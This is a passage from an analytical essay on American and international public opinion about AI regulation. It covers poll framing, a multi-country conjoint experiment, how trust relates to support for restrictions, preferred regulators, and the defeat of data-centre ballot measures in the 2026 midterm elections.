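Between a fifth and a third of Americans seem to want a halt even when offered milder rules. Many more would accept one if the alternative were to do nothing. An organisation can therefore show public support for a ban, or public opposition to one, by choosing which alternative its poll offers.

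Quinnipiac mentioned slower development as a drawback when it asked about independent standards, and 86 per cent of respondents still supported them. But about three-quarters of respondents may have seen slower development as a benefit, since 47 per cent in the same poll wanted AI companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop.

A poll question is a better test if it mentions something people might fear losing. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters chose developing AI carefully over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries such as China. Even in this question, the possible loss was national rather than a personal one, such as more expensive software or a longer wait for a new medicine.

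People are also less sure about policy tools than about aims. On the off-switch question, 9 per cent were unsure. When ITIF asked about the government's actions against Anthropic in February, 20 per cent were unsure about using emergency laws to force a company to comply, and 30 per cent about supply chain risk designations. Polls are therefore less useful to lawmakers when they have to choose between tools like these.

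### Choosing between kinds of regulation

Researchers can learn more about what people value by making them give something up. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) did this in a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Participants chose between packages whose features varied at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters.

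Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally.

Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation (about 56 per cent of the time against 44). They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but by only about 3 points each.

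The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same aim. When both aimed at safety, each had an even chance on average. If p is the share of people who chose safety when the aims differed, then:

0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × p = 0.56

p = (0.56 − 0.215) / 0.57 ≈ 0.61

About 60 per cent chose safety over innovation when they could not have both, a clear preference but a much narrower one than Quinnipiac's 86 to 9. Part of the difference comes from the mix of countries, since Americans preferred safety more strongly than people in most of the other countries.

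Some respondents chose without much thought. The proposal listed first won 56 per cent of the time whatever it contained, so listing a proposal first helped it more than half as much as aiming it at safety did. About 39 per cent of respondents failed a demanding attention check. Neither problem explains the preference for safety, because the researchers randomised the order and respondents who passed the check preferred safety slightly more. But both suggest that many people had no firm view on how governments should regulate AI.

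The results also show that wanting regulation is different from wanting caution. Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.59 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.54 in Britain, 5.40 in the United States and 4.77 in India. But China was the only country where the preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant. Chinese respondents who want regulation may want it to help the industry grow.

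Countries disagreed more about who should make the rules. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and respondents in India and South Africa had no clear preference. International rules were more popular than national ones everywhere except China, where respondents preferred national rules, and the United States, where they were divided.

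### Trust in companies and trust in government

If people distrust AI companies, they might want the government to restrict them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* tested this with a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The researchers used trust to predict support for policies that would slow AI development and policies that would ban some advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans. They then added perceived risk as a predictor, measured by how likely people thought AI was to harm them, other people or humanity as a whole.

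The table gives standardised coefficients, adjusted for the other measures and for traits such as age and income. Positive numbers mean more support for the policy.

| Predictor | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, with risk added | Bans | Bans, with risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
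| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

People who trusted AI companies wanted fewer restrictions, but perceived risk predicted support for restrictions much more strongly. Trust in companies no longer predicted support for bans once the analysis included perceived risk. Trust may lead people to see less danger and therefore oppose bans, but people who think AI is dangerous may also come to distrust the companies that build it. A single survey cannot separate these explanations.

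Trust in government seems to increase support for restrictions, but this result is fragile. Before accounting for other kinds of trust, people who trusted government more tended to support slowing AI less (correlation −0.28). They also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself, and both kinds of trust went with opposition to restrictions. Greater trust in government went with more support for restrictions only among people with similar trust in companies and AI. Two of the three questions used to measure trust in government also asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is different from trusting them. Using only the question about trust reduced the coefficient for slowing AI from 0.23 to 0.09.

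Many Americans distrust both. Consider two people who trust AI technology equally, one of whom is a standard deviation lower on trust in both companies and government. Before accounting for perceived risk, the table predicts that this person's support for slowing AI will differ by:

0.27 − 0.23 = 0.04 standard deviations

The effects of distrusting AI companies and distrusting government nearly cancel out. The predicted difference is still small, at 0.12, with the single question on government trust. A dispute that lowered trust in AI companies might therefore do little to increase support for regulation if it also lowered trust in government, as one between Anthropic and the Pentagon could.

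However, most people who distrust the government still want it to act. In the USC survey, 71 per cent did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society on data centres, and 59 per cent said the same of the national government. But 78 per cent said the government was doing too little to regulate data centres, so at least 37 per cent of respondents (59 + 78 − 100) must have held both views of the government. Some of them may distrust the government because it has done so little, and others may hope that their state or town will act instead.

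Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government was significantly linked to agreement that AI requires regulation. This need not contradict the 2023 study, because a person who trusts the companies can welcome some rules while opposing a slowdown or ban. Trust was, however, related to who people thought should write the rules. Those with more trust in government preferred government rules more strongly, and those with more trust in technology firms preferred them less, though even this group leaned slightly towards government.

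The link between trust and views on regulation in the United States may also have changed since 2023, when Joe Biden was president. In the January Fox News poll, 63 per cent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were one of the few groups in which a majority, 57 per cent, were confident. People who trust a government that opposes strong rules may not want them either.

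### Who should make the rules

Americans tend to prefer AI regulators from outside both government and industry. Navigator Research asked respondents to pick the three groups they would trust most to regulate AI, and 48 per cent included independent experts. A third chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21 per cent, and 17 per cent trusted none of the groups listed.

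An independent scientific or ethics review board also came first in ITIF's poll, but with only 22 per cent. The military and AI companies each got 14 per cent, and 25 per cent of respondents were not sure whom to trust. These lower figures are not directly comparable with Navigator's, because Navigator let people choose three groups and ITIF's poll was mainly about military uses.

When a poll doesn't offer experts as an answer, the result can look like support for self-regulation. Balara reports that 28 per cent of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, ahead of state governments (26 per cent), Congress (24 per cent) and the president (11 per cent). The industry came first only because support for government oversight, 61 per cent in total, was split among three answers. The AI Policy Institute found almost the same level of support when it offered a simple choice between government-led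 safety standards (62 per cent) and company-led ones (24 per cent).

The preference for independent experts poses a practical problem because experts cannot make law. Someone has to appoint them, pay them and punish companies that ignore them. Without legal powers, they may also need a company's permission to see its data or publish their findings, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. Some respondents may have chosen experts mainly because they disliked the other options.

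Americans are also divided over which level of government should regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 52 per cent wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to take the lead. But there is little support for Trump's attempt to override state AI laws. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 50 per cent would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20 per cent would let them set their own rules indefinitely, and 16 per cent would bar them from regulating it.

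### Data centres and the midterm elections

Public opinion is more likely to change policy if it affects how people vote, or if politicians expect it to. Polls about the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether AI affected votes. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan as saying that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". But *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reported from exit polls that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters.

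A voter may consider data centres important and still rank the cost of living higher. Far fewer of Navigator's respondents chose AI as a priority than chose inflation. Opposition to data centres also did not override party loyalty. CBS News found that most Republicans did not want a new data centre in their area, yet they still voted mostly for Republican candidates.

Local ballot measures let people vote on data centres without choosing a party. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. Mills reports that the side opposed to development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported them. In the one exception, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a proposed review requirement.

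*Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) cites reports from Illinois that nearly 80 per cent of voters in Joliet, near Chicago, and 83 per cent in Chouteau Township, near St. Louis, opposed data centres. The Joliet referendum was only advisory, so a vote against data centres did not always mean a ban. Towns that hold such votes may also not be typical, because they are more likely to have a project or an organised campaign.

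A yes-or-no ballot may also make people look more opposed to data centres than they are. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 per cent preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI had to meet safety, security and job-protection rules, 38 per cent preferred a ban and 47 per cent preferred the data centre.

The reasons people gave had little to do with the safety disputes at AI companies. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises anger over utility costs and pollution, and Mills also mentions water use. Governing reported that residents of Monterey Park, California, had complained of noise, air pollution and electricity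 rates before voters banned data centres there in June.

Wider unease about AI may have added to these complaints. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, thought it influenced how people saw data centres. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless", and some wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance. His view is plausible, but focus groups cannot show how many votes this unease changed. A person could vote against a data centre because of its electricity use and have no opinion on whether OpenAI tests its models properly.

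Some politicians seem to have responded. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic campaigns, said that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had both become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mamo thought public resistance explained the change, though he had not seen their private polling. Abbott lost his race and Shapiro won his. The industry was also spending heavily. Leading the Future, a political network backed by technology investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in 2025, and its affiliates supported candidates from both parties.

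US federal policy remains far from what most people tell pollsters they want. Lundgren and Tallberg describe the American approach as putting innovation first, relying on companies to regulate themselves and favouring national over international rules. This was the least popular of the eight possible combinations across the seven countries. The most popular combined safety, government authority and international cooperation, and was closest to the European Union's approach.

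The gap can last partly because AI has low salience for voters. Few people voted mainly on AI in the midterms, and 16 days later Trump spoke out against robust regulation. Voters who disliked his approach had no obvious alternative. Labow reports that 31 per cent of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI, but only 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, while 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither party.
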